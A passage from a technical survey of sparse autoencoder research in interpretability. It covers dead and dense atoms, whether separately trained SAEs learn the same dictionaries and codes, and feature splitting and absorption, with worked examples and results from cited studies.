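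SAE training usually starts with random atoms, which point partly in directions that the activations hardly occupy. If 40% of the dimensions were empty, about 40% of a random atom's squared length would lie in them, and its readings would be about 23% smaller than those of an atom entirely in the occupied part. The atoms that a TopK SAE selects early can turn toward the occupied part, which makes their readings even larger. Atoms that aren't selected don't affect the reconstruction, so they get no training signal and can remain inactive permanently.

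Active subspace initialization, which Wang and colleagues propose, gives all the atoms a better start:

1. Collect a batch of activations and subtract their average.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition and keep the directions with the largest singular values. Wang and colleagues usually keep 768 of 4,096.
3. Draw random atoms and remove the part of each that lies outside the chosen directions.
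4. Copy the atoms into the encoder rows, so that each atom's reading starts out matched to its direction.
5. Train as usual. The atoms are free to leave the chosen subspace.

If the first two of three axes are the chosen directions, for instance, the atom (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) becomes (0.6, 0.48, 0).

They compared this with AuxK, an extra loss term that trains dead atoms to reconstruct whatever the other atoms missed. With 32,768 atoms and k = 50, the results for the attention output of Llama's middle layer were:

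| Training method | Dead atoms | Normalized squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| With AuxK | 55 | 0.322 |
| With active subspace initialization | 4 | 0.317 |

The number of dead atoms is a poor guide to how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Almost half of the atoms were dead in the ordinary SAE, but putting them to use reduced the error by only 5%. In layer 7, the new initialization left 5,308 dead atoms and AuxK left only 98, yet the new initialization had the lower error.

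The benefit depends on choosing the right subspace, since starting the atoms in a random one made all the measures worse. The method made little difference on the residual stream of the middle layer, which is close to full rank. It also failed when training began with many active atoms and gradually reduced the number. Wang and colleagues observed that the atoms drift out of the chosen subspace during this reduction.

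With one million atoms, an ordinary TopK SAE had 87% dead atoms. Wang and colleagues reduced this to below 1% by using the new initialization and also changing the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. At this size, the initialization alone still left many dead atoms, more than AuxK did.

The usual optimizer, Adam, bases each adjustment partly on a running record of past ones, called momentum. If an atom has been inactive for a long time, its record is out of date, and the next adjustment can be large enough to make it inactive again. SparseAdam updates an atom and its record only when the atom has a training signal.

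### How strong the case for low rank is

Wang and colleagues found that SAEs trained on activations with a lower effective rank tended to have more dead atoms. They trained further SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B to check this. With 32,768 atoms, the shares of dead atoms were:

| Activation | Effective rank | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
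| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, attention | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs always do worse than the residual stream of the same layer. But effective rank can't be the whole explanation, because the residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at k = 32 one has 45.7% dead atoms and the other 0.3%. Wang and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't determine the causal mechanism.

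*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) tested whether uneven variance causes dead atoms, using an extreme case. In the middle layer of Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of 4,096 directions account for 99% of the variance. Before training, with the average activation subtracted, 73% of randomly chosen atoms never ranked among the top k. As the researchers gradually evened out the variance across directions, the share of dead atoms fell steadily, reaching zero well before the variances were equal.

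This shows that uneven variance can cause dead atoms, but it is weaker evidence about attention outputs, which use thousands of dimensions. Simon and colleagues found that uneven variance left many atoms dead only when the effective rank was below about 2% of the dimensions, and they used the variance version of effective rank, which gives lower values.

### Atoms killed by the average activation

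Simon and colleagues found another cause of atoms that never fire, and it affects many more models. Suppose one coordinate of every activation is about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder row with 0.01 in that coordinate gets a constant contribution of about 10 and is active on nearly every input, while a row with −0.01 gets about −10 and never becomes active.

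The ratio γ measures how far the activations are off-center. It is the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random encoder rows tested on 100,000 activations, the predicted share with negative readings on every activation is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is practically zero for γ = 1, about 20% for γ = 5, and close to 50% for very large γ. A TopK SAE can lose far more atoms, because it selects the ones best aligned with the average activation every time.

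Across 454 layers from models of language, images, proteins and DNA, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of atoms that were dead in a TopK SAE before training. Subtracting the average from the activations, as a causal test, reduced this share from 83% to almost zero for the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

The SAE's learned shift could in principle have the same effect, but it learns too slowly. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of the atoms were still dead after two million training steps. AuxK doesn't solve this either, because it gives no signal to atoms with negative readings.

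A few extreme activations can distort the mean, so subtracting it isn't always safe. In one layer of ModernBERT, subtracting the mean raised the share of dead atoms from 55% to 89%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced that share to zero.

The same problem might explain some of Wang and colleagues' dead atoms. They subtracted the average when measuring effective rank, but they initialized all offsets and shifts in their SAEs to zero. If so, active subspace initialization could have helped partly by making the atoms less aligned with the average.

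### Other remedies

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also attributes dead atoms to a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training and to competition from atoms that have already captured the common patterns. One of the earliest remedies was resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023. It periodically replaces dead atoms with new ones based on activations that the SAE reconstructs badly.

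Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change the encoder instead. They require the dot product of each encoder row with its atom to be exactly 1, so that an atom present with strength 1 adds 1 to its own reading. For example, if the atom is (1, 0) and the row is (0.5, 1), their dot product is 0.5. Adding half of the atom to the row gives (1, 1), which raises the dot product to 1. In their tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, ordinary ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 atoms had roughly 20% dead atoms, while SAEs with this constraint had almost none.

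The condition doesn't guarantee that an atom will ever become active. The row (1, 0) satisfies it for the atom (1, 0), but if the first coordinate of every activation is negative, the atom never becomes active. So the method may still need to subtract the average activation first.

Percentages from these studies aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues call an atom dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens, whereas Simon and colleagues use 100,000 test examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests an activation rate below 0.01% as one possible threshold.

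### Atoms that are active too often

A few atoms have the opposite problem and are active on a large share of tokens, even when the SAE's codes are sparse overall. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense atoms, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens.

Most of the densest atoms come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose a model represents the position in a sentence as a number between −2 and 2 along a direction p. If weights can't be negative, the SAE needs one atom along p and another along −p. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) solves this one-dimensional case exactly and finds that the best SAE uses one atom if the number is usually zero, and two opposite atoms otherwise. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative weights, such as *AbsTopK* (2025), which keeps the k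 readings with the largest absolute values.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense atoms are a by-product of training. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense atoms from the activations of layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense atoms. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other atoms, dense atoms appeared again. They got the same result for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 atoms. So the dense atoms come from a particular part of the activations, although this test doesn't show that the model uses that part.

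Some dense atoms point in directions that hardly affect which token the model predicts, but experiments suggest that the model uses at least one such direction to regulate its confidence. Removing a pair of these atoms from the activations made the model's predictions less spread out over the possible next tokens. The effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the model from rescaling its activations in response.

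Other dense atoms track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, or raise the probability of tokens that begin with a certain letter. It makes sense that such signals are often active, since a model always has to represent its position in a sentence.

Another group of atoms seems to change meaning from text to text. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed activations along such directions, and another language model judged which of the two topics the resulting text was closer to. For this pair, the judge was undecided in 4% of cases when given examples from the same text, but in 71% when given examples from other texts. The direction may represent whichever topic is current, so a single label for the atom would be misleading.

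Sun and colleagues conclude that many dense atoms represent real signals that aren't sparse, and they argue against penalties designed to remove them. But they could explain fewer than half of the dense atoms, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Even when the signals are real, the atoms may not point along them. If two signals along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are always present, atoms along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), together with their opposites, reconstruct the activations just as well. Either set usually needs two active atoms, so we can't identify the true directions by counting active atoms.

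## Whether repeated training finds the same dictionary and the same codes

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If two SAEs differ only in their seeds but learn different atoms, some of those atoms must reflect the starting weights as well as the language model. Nelson and colleagues therefore call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" requirement. Assuming there is only one true dictionary, if two runs disagree, at least one has failed to recover it.

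Agreement between runs alone doesn't show that the atoms are right. A method that always returned the coordinate axes would produce the same dictionary every time. Two runs can also make the same mistake. In the earlier example of a network that adds positive multiples of a and b, minimizing L1 picks the atom between them every time.

### Matching atoms and comparing codes

Atoms have no fixed order, so researchers first pair each atom in one dictionary with an atom in the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The average cosine similarity of the pairs measures how similar the dictionaries are.

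This average depends heavily on the number of atoms and dimensions. Two random dictionaries with 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions would score about 0.14, but two with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6. The average also doesn't show how agreement varies across atoms. A score of 0.7 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.7, or that half of the atoms match perfectly and the other half have a cosine of 0.4.

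To compare codes, researchers encode the same activation with both SAEs. The overlap is the number of matched atoms active in both codes, divided by the number active in at least one. The code distance is the length of the difference between the codes, divided by the average length of a code. For the codes (3, 4, 0.1, 0) and (3, 4, 0, 0.1), the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5, but the distance is about 0.03, because the codes differ only in very small weights.

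### The dispute over how stable SAEs are

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They matched the two SAEs' encoder rows and atoms separately, and counted an atom as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their atoms. SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

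The cosines formed one cluster of high values and another of low values, so most of the unmatched atoms fell well short of a match. The unmatched share fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine runs, about 35% of an SAE's atoms still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched atoms were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its cosine with its partner in a second SAE was only about 0.1.

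Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, were more optimistic. They argued that researchers should make consistency a standard test for SAEs, and that good scores are achievable. Their TopK SAEs had an average matched cosine of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. The Pythia experiments differ in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP layer | Residual stream after layer 8 |
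| Number of atoms | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Measure | Share of atoms with a cosine of at least 0.7, for both encoder rows and atoms | Average cosine of matched atoms |
| Choice of settings | Not based on agreement | Highest agreement among the settings tried |
| Result for TopK | 42% | 0.82 |

The choice of measure explains part of the difference between the two results. If 42% of atoms had a cosine of 0.95 with their partners and the rest had 0.6, the average would be 0.75. But it doesn't explain all of the difference, because about 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Their smaller dictionary probably also raised agreement, since Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the number of atoms grows. Agreement also falls as k grows, and Song and colleagues' best setting was k = 20, the lowest they tried.

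The studies' results also differ on which type of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with TopK, whereas Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs scored only 0.47 on Pythia-160M. Inactive atoms might explain the low score, because Song and colleagues report that their L1 SAEs had more dead and rarely active atoms, and an atom that gets little training stays close to its random starting direction.

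*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports Paulo and Belrose on this point. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and checked how often each atom reappeared in another run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the atoms were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. In L1 SAEs with similar sparsity, 81% of the atoms were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

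Common atoms are more stable than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, atoms active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average matched cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. Matched atoms with a higher cosine also had more similar descriptions. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

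More training data makes SAEs agree more closely on their atoms, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its atoms stop changing. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference, but just 2% of the atoms had a close match in the reference SAE. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. Even very long training may not remove all the disagreement, since the share of unstable atoms in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

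### When the dictionary doesn't determine the code

Two SAEs that learn the same dictionary may still encode the same vector with different atoms. For example, if the dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, the vector (3, 3) is 3 times the first plus 3 times the second, and also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. With k = 2, one SAE could use the first pair and another the second, and both would reconstruct the vector perfectly.

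Nelson and colleagues turn this kind of example into a theorem. For any k ≥ 2, in a space with at least k dimensions, they construct a dictionary that has no unique good encoder. If a continuous encoder activates at most k atoms and keeps the error within some limit, another encoder does the same but activates different atoms on some inputs. The only other requirement is that some reconstruction has a component in the plane that contains the two competing pairs.

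Their dictionary is an extreme case. It has k perpendicular atoms and a competing pair in the plane of the last two, and all its other atoms also lie in the space spanned by those k. With k = 40, such a dictionary for Pythia-160M would occupy only 40 of the 768 dimensions. The theorem therefore proves that a stable dictionary isn't always enough for stable codes, but it doesn't show that SAEs learn dictionaries like this one.

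On real activations, the codes do vary between training runs. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on Pythia-160M. Matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.813, close to Song and colleagues' result, but the overlap of active atoms was only 0.398. On average, two codes for the same activation shared about 23 of their 40 atoms.

### An isometry condition for the atoms in use

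The restricted isometry property, described earlier, is infeasible to check because it covers every small set of atoms. Nelson and colleagues propose an approximate version that covers only sets that come up in the data. Each set consists of the atoms active in the code of at least one of two independently chosen activations. For any weights on these atoms, the squared length of the weighted sum must be within a fraction δ of the sum of the squared weights.

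This excludes a huge number of combinations that never occur, but it doesn't exclude near-duplicates. If "red" and "scarlet" are each active on some input, then some pair of activations includes both. If their cosine is 0.99, δ must be at least 0.99.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if both meet this condition for some δ below 1 and reconstruct every activation to within a small error ε. For each atom, there must also be two active sets that share only that atom, and the weights within each active set must vary in all k directions. The differences between the two SAEs' atoms and codes shrink to zero as ε does.

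The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's in matching subspaces first and then single atoms. When Nelson and colleagues formalized their proof in the proof-checking language Lean, they found that their assumption about varied weights was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

The theorem requires a much smaller error than SAEs achieve on language models. For k = 40 and activations of length one, its conditions can hold only if ε is below about 0.007, even if the atoms are perfectly conditioned (δ = 0). The errors of the Pythia-160M SAEs have a typical length of about 0.4. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to them, and experiments are needed to determine whether their codes agree.

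### Signed codes, better conditioning and a stronger encoder

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE, adding them one at a time.

The first step was to allow negative weights, as AbsTopK does, so that one atom can replace a pair of opposite atoms. Such a pair is linearly dependent, so a dictionary that contains it violates the isometry condition.

Next, they added a conditioning penalty. For each activation, it takes the 2k atoms with the largest readings, adds up each atom's squared cosines with the other selected atoms, and averages these sums. The average is 0.36 for two atoms with a cosine of 0.6, and about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. The penalty acts on the SAE's atoms and leaves the language model unchanged, unlike methods that impose orthogonality on the model itself.

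Finally, they used the multi-step encoder described earlier. The results on Pythia-160M were:

| SAE | Squared error | Conditioning score | Matched cosine | Overlap | Code distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| With signed codes | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| With the penalty added | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| With the multi-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

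Signed codes increased the overlap by far the most, from about 23 to about 31 shared atoms out of 40. The penalty spread out the atoms that compete for the same activation almost as well as random directions, but the overlap fell. The multi-step encoder had the lowest overlap, but its codes were closer together than those of the TopK SAEs, so its disagreements probably involve smaller weights.

The penalty did have the intended effect on the dictionary. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. But the SAEs' own one-step encoders, trained with the same penalty, had a higher overlap of 0.526. If the dictionary and the activation determined the code, a good search should produce at least as much overlap as the encoders. Part of the encoders' overlap may therefore come from their similar design, which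 leads them to choose the same code from several that fit about equally well.

With all three changes, the overlap on artificial data was 0.997, but it fell to 0.873 when the feature directions formed clusters, which makes the features harder to tell apart. On Pythia-160M it fell much further, to 0.375. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the main obstacle on real activations, but say the dictionaries might also be too small. On the image model DINOv2, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585, and the multi-step encoder then lowered it to 0.356.

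More stable codes did not make the SAEs noticeably more useful on SAEBench. Accuracy at detecting known concepts stayed between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four versions. The ordinary TopK SAE was best at removing spurious correlations, scoring 0.381, compared with 0.330 for the version with the most stable codes. That test sets weights to zero, which may favour TopK because a zero in a TopK code clearly means that something is absent.

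### Training the atoms in a fixed order

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) tries to make SAEs learn their atoms in the same order in every training run. Matryoshka SAEs already do this roughly, by training each of a few nested groups of atoms to reconstruct activations on its own. An ordered SAE treats every position in the dictionary as a possible cutoff. If a code uses atoms 3, 17 and 40 and the cutoff is 20, the SAE has to reconstruct the activation from atoms 3 and 17. The early atoms therefore learn whatever reduces the error most.

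According to one theorem, if the true dictionary has a high enough spark and all weights are non-negative, the best ordered SAE recovers the true atoms from most to least frequent. The spark condition already makes the dictionary unique up to order, so ordering the atoms removes only an ambiguity that matching them between runs can resolve after training. The claim about frequency also needs an assumption about the features' strengths. Suppose one feature has strength 1 and is active 10% of the time, while a second, perpendicular feature has strength 10 and is active 5% of the time. With room for one atom, leaving out the first feature gives an average squared error of 0.1 and leaving out the second gives 5, so the rarer feature should come first.

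Ordering may still help training find a better solution. On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true features, compared with 0.48 for ordinary SAEs. Between runs, the average cosine was 0.66 for ordered SAEs and 0.57 for ordinary ones. The ordinary SAEs were therefore more similar to one another than to the true features, which suggests that they shared some errors.

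On Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms, ordered SAEs were more stable than Matryoshka SAEs over roughly the first thousand atoms, but less stable on average over the whole dictionary. Results on the smaller Pythia-70M followed the same pattern. Ordering seems to make the most important atoms more reproducible and the others less reproducible.

### How training gets stuck

Repeated training can give different results partly because a run can end in a local minimum, where no small change reduces the error even though a much better solution exists. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyze this in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* for features so rare that they almost always occur alone. The total error is then a sum of one term per feature.

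Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally common, and a TopK SAE has two atoms and k = 1. If the first atom's readings are positive for both features and the second atom's are negative, the first atom has to represent both features, while the second is never selected and stays dead. The lowest average squared error the first atom can reach is 0.5 per feature, for example by reconstructing both as (0.5, 0.5), whereas using both atoms could bring the error to zero. In a larger SAE, the starting weights affect which features share an atom, so different seeds can lead to different mistakes.

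Tang and colleagues also show that, in the limit of very rare features, an SAE is optimal exactly when it perfectly reconstructs each feature on its own. This condition doesn't always single out the true atoms. The loss they analyze has no sparsity penalty, so a ReLU SAE with a pair of opposite atoms along every coordinate axis would reconstruct every activation perfectly without learning any features. Training runs that escape local minima can therefore still find different dictionaries if the loss has several equally good solutions. The analysis leaves out most of the interference between features that are active together.

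### Whether several dictionaries could be valid

Two training runs can produce different dictionaries without either being wrong. If a model had 100 equally important features and each 40-atom SAE recovered 40 of them at random, two SAEs would share only 16 on average, even though every atom in both was correct. Paulo and Belrose found interpretable but unmatched atoms, which fits this explanation. The instability of rare atoms fits too, since a small dictionary would leave out the rare features.

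Song and colleagues simulated this situation with 800 features and 80 atoms in 20 dimensions. The atoms had an average cosine of 0.74 with their closest features and 0.62 with the atoms of another run. Random atoms would average about 0.65 and 0.5 on the same measures, so these results are hard to interpret.

They also tested the opposite case, with 80 features and 160 atoms. The best-matching atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but the average between runs was only 0.77. Both SAEs learned nearly all the features, and many of the extra atoms were alternative versions of them. A low score between runs can therefore underestimate how well each SAE has recovered the features.

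Linear dependence among the features may also cause runs to differ. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane, so the spark is at most 3, far too low to guarantee unique codes with eight active features. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly in every run. Atoms for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found similar subspaces.

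Something similar may happen in GPT-2. The directions that best describe the unstable atoms of one SAE describe those of another almost as well. But the unstable atoms have an effective rank of about 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable atoms. Finding a shared subspace of more than 450 dimensions is much less specific than recovering a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable atom arises in this way.

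Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs imply different mechanisms, they "surely cannot both be correct". That is true if each atom is supposed to be a variable the model uses. But if a model stores the days of the week in a circle, two SAEs could describe the circle's plane with different atoms and be equally correct. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends treating it as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting its stability across seeds.

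The atoms that vary between runs also tend to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either stable atoms or four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable atoms being active less often. Removing the unstable atoms had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Many unstable atoms respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable atoms.

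Measuring stability can also reveal a failure that interpretability scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The automatic descriptions of the atoms could still score well, but few of the atoms reappeared in other runs.

They also built more stable SAEs by pooling the atoms from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the atoms that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. But during that training, some atoms moved toward directions that reappear less often, which suggests that these directions also help with reconstruction.

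## Features that are sums of other features

In the simulation with 100 features, SAEs had trouble with the 20 that lay in a single plane. Such linear dependence could easily arise in a language model, because many concepts are combinations of others (a red triangle is red and a triangle) or special cases of them (a labrador is a dog). A method that rewards short codes tends to give these concepts their own atoms, even if the model builds them from separate features.

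### Why one atom is cheaper than two

Suppose a model represents a red triangle by adding two perpendicular unit vectors, "red" and "triangle". As in the earlier three-atom example, encoding it with a single "red triangle" atom halfway between them lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and L1 from 2 to 1.41 without changing the reconstruction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this feature composition in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

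Using one atom for each combination reduces the number of active atoms but requires a larger dictionary. Three colours and three shapes need six atoms if each colour and shape has its own, but nine if each combination does. A small dictionary may not have room for the combinations, while a large one does, so adding atoms can make a dictionary worse at showing the individual parts.

An SAE can also learn a combination instead of a rare feature, as Demian Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. Suppose an SAE has three atoms and the data has three perpendicular features of strength 1. Features 1 and 2 often occur together, and feature 3 is rare. The SAE can learn all three features, or the first two and their combination. With λ = 0.1, the combined atom lowers the loss by about 0.056 whenever features 1 and 2 occur together. Having no atom for feature 3 raises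 the loss by about 0.90 whenever it occurs. Learning the combination therefore gives a lower average loss if features 1 and 2 occur together more than about 16 times as often as feature 3 occurs.

Toy experiments show the same tendency. In one experiment, a small network compressed two colours and two shapes into two dimensions, with one colour and one shape in every sample. SAEs trained on the result mostly learned the four combinations. When colour and shape always had equal strengths, every sample was a multiple of one combination, so the combinations were arguably the natural features. But the SAEs also mostly learned the combinations when the two strengths varied independently. When three quarters of the samples contained only a colour or only a shape, more SAEs learned the separate features, though not reliably.

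### Feature splitting

As a dictionary grows, broad atoms tend to split into several narrower ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 atoms, Bricken and colleagues found one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. In a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, they found separate atoms for "the" in texts on complex analysis and in texts on topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model's own features might be even narrower, and that a small dictionary summarizes them.

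Till suggests instead that the model may have one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and that the SAE uses its extra atoms for combinations of them. Both explanations predict narrower atoms in wider dictionaries, so we can't tell from the splitting which is right.

Some evidence favours Till's account. Bussmann and colleagues report that when an SAE was doubled in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's atoms represented new concepts. The others covered much the same concepts as before, but more sparsely. A second SAE trained on the atoms of the first can also break an atom for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This shows that the atom's direction shares parts with other atoms, although the model might still use "Einstein" as a feature in its own right.

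Till proposed penalizing cosines between atoms, on the assumption that the true features are close to perpendicular. In a quick test on a one-layer model with 8,192 atoms, such a penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active atoms. So an SAE can make its atoms more nearly perpendicular with little loss in reconstruction, but they aren't necessarily the right atoms. A similar penalty didn't help in the toy experiment with colours and shapes. The combinations in that experiment have the same angles to one another as the separate features do, so a penalty on cosines doesn't favour either set.

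### Feature absorption

A combined atom can also save weight without adding an atom to the dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied hierarchies, in which one feature (the child) occurs only with another (the parent). For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its "short" atom and leave the "starts with S" atom inactive on that word.

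Let δ be the amount of the "starts with S" direction that the "short" atom takes over. If the two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and atoms have length one, the code for "short" changes as follows:

| δ | Weight on "starts with S" | Weight on "short" | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The reconstruction is exact in every row, and codes for other words that start with S stay the same. L1 keeps falling until absorption is complete. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which atoms can have any length. Absorption works here because "short" never occurs without its parent. If an SAE replaced "triangle" with "red triangle", it would have no good atom for a blue triangle.

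A high spark does not prevent absorption. The two true directions are perpendicular, and the two atoms after absorption are linearly independent, so codes are unique in either dictionary, but both dictionaries fit the data. Hillar and Sommer's theorem rules out this ambiguity by assuming that features occur in every combination, which would have to include "short" without "starts with S".

Chanin and colleagues first tested this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child but still recovered the other two.

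They then examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One SAE has an atom that appears to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", but an atom specific to that word does. They found a "starts with S" direction by training a classifier on labeled examples. The second atom's cosine with this direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's. But the second atom is about five times as active on "short" as the main atom normally is on S-words, so it contributes a similar amount of the direction.

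Removing the "short" atom from the activation reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than removing any other atom. Removing the same atom without its "starts with S" component had little effect. So the model uses the spelling information in this activation, but the SAE represents it in an atom that someone looking for spelling features would probably miss.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives average rates of up to about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues consider their measure an underestimate because it counts only cases in which the main atom is completely inactive and a single other atom clearly takes its place. However, the survey notes that the measure compares atoms with directions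 from a trained classifier, not with the model's own units. If the model itself handled "short" separately from other S-words, a dictionary whose S-word atom did not activate on "short" could describe the model correctly.

Changing the sparsity doesn't fully solve the problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs mix correlated features when too few or too many atoms are active, and that most SAEs in use have too few. Chanin and colleagues see a similar trade-off in Gemma Scope, where first-letter atoms tend to miss many words in the sparser SAEs and respond to too many in the less sparse ones. For a strict hierarchy, however, full absorption has the lowest L1 for any positive λ, as the table above shows.

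Sometimes the parent replaces the children instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", whose directions share a "fruit" component of length one and each have a separate part of length α. Suppose j of them are active, and each active atom adds λ to the loss. Coding them one by one costs λj. Using only a "fruit" atom costs λ for the atom plus a squared error of α²j, which is cheaper if

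λ > α²j/(j − 1).

With α² = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 for two active children and 0.125 for five. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, although here the family members disappear. In their simulations, trained TopK SAEs switched strategy close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a parent atom and separate atoms for what distinguished the children, a combination the simple comparison leaves out.

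### What an optimal dictionary can contain

A hierarchy makes absorption attractive, and William Dorrell proves a stronger result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, that an optimal dictionary can't contain an atom that is active only when another one is. His proof assumes a perfect search for non-negative codes that minimize squared error plus an L1 penalty.

The proof works by finding small changes that would lower the loss. The result uses each atom's normalized weight, which is the difference between its weight on an input and its average weight over the data, divided by that average. An inactive atom has a normalized weight of −1. In an optimal dictionary, the negative of the cosine between atoms A and B must lie within the range of B's normalized weights on the inputs where A is inactive.

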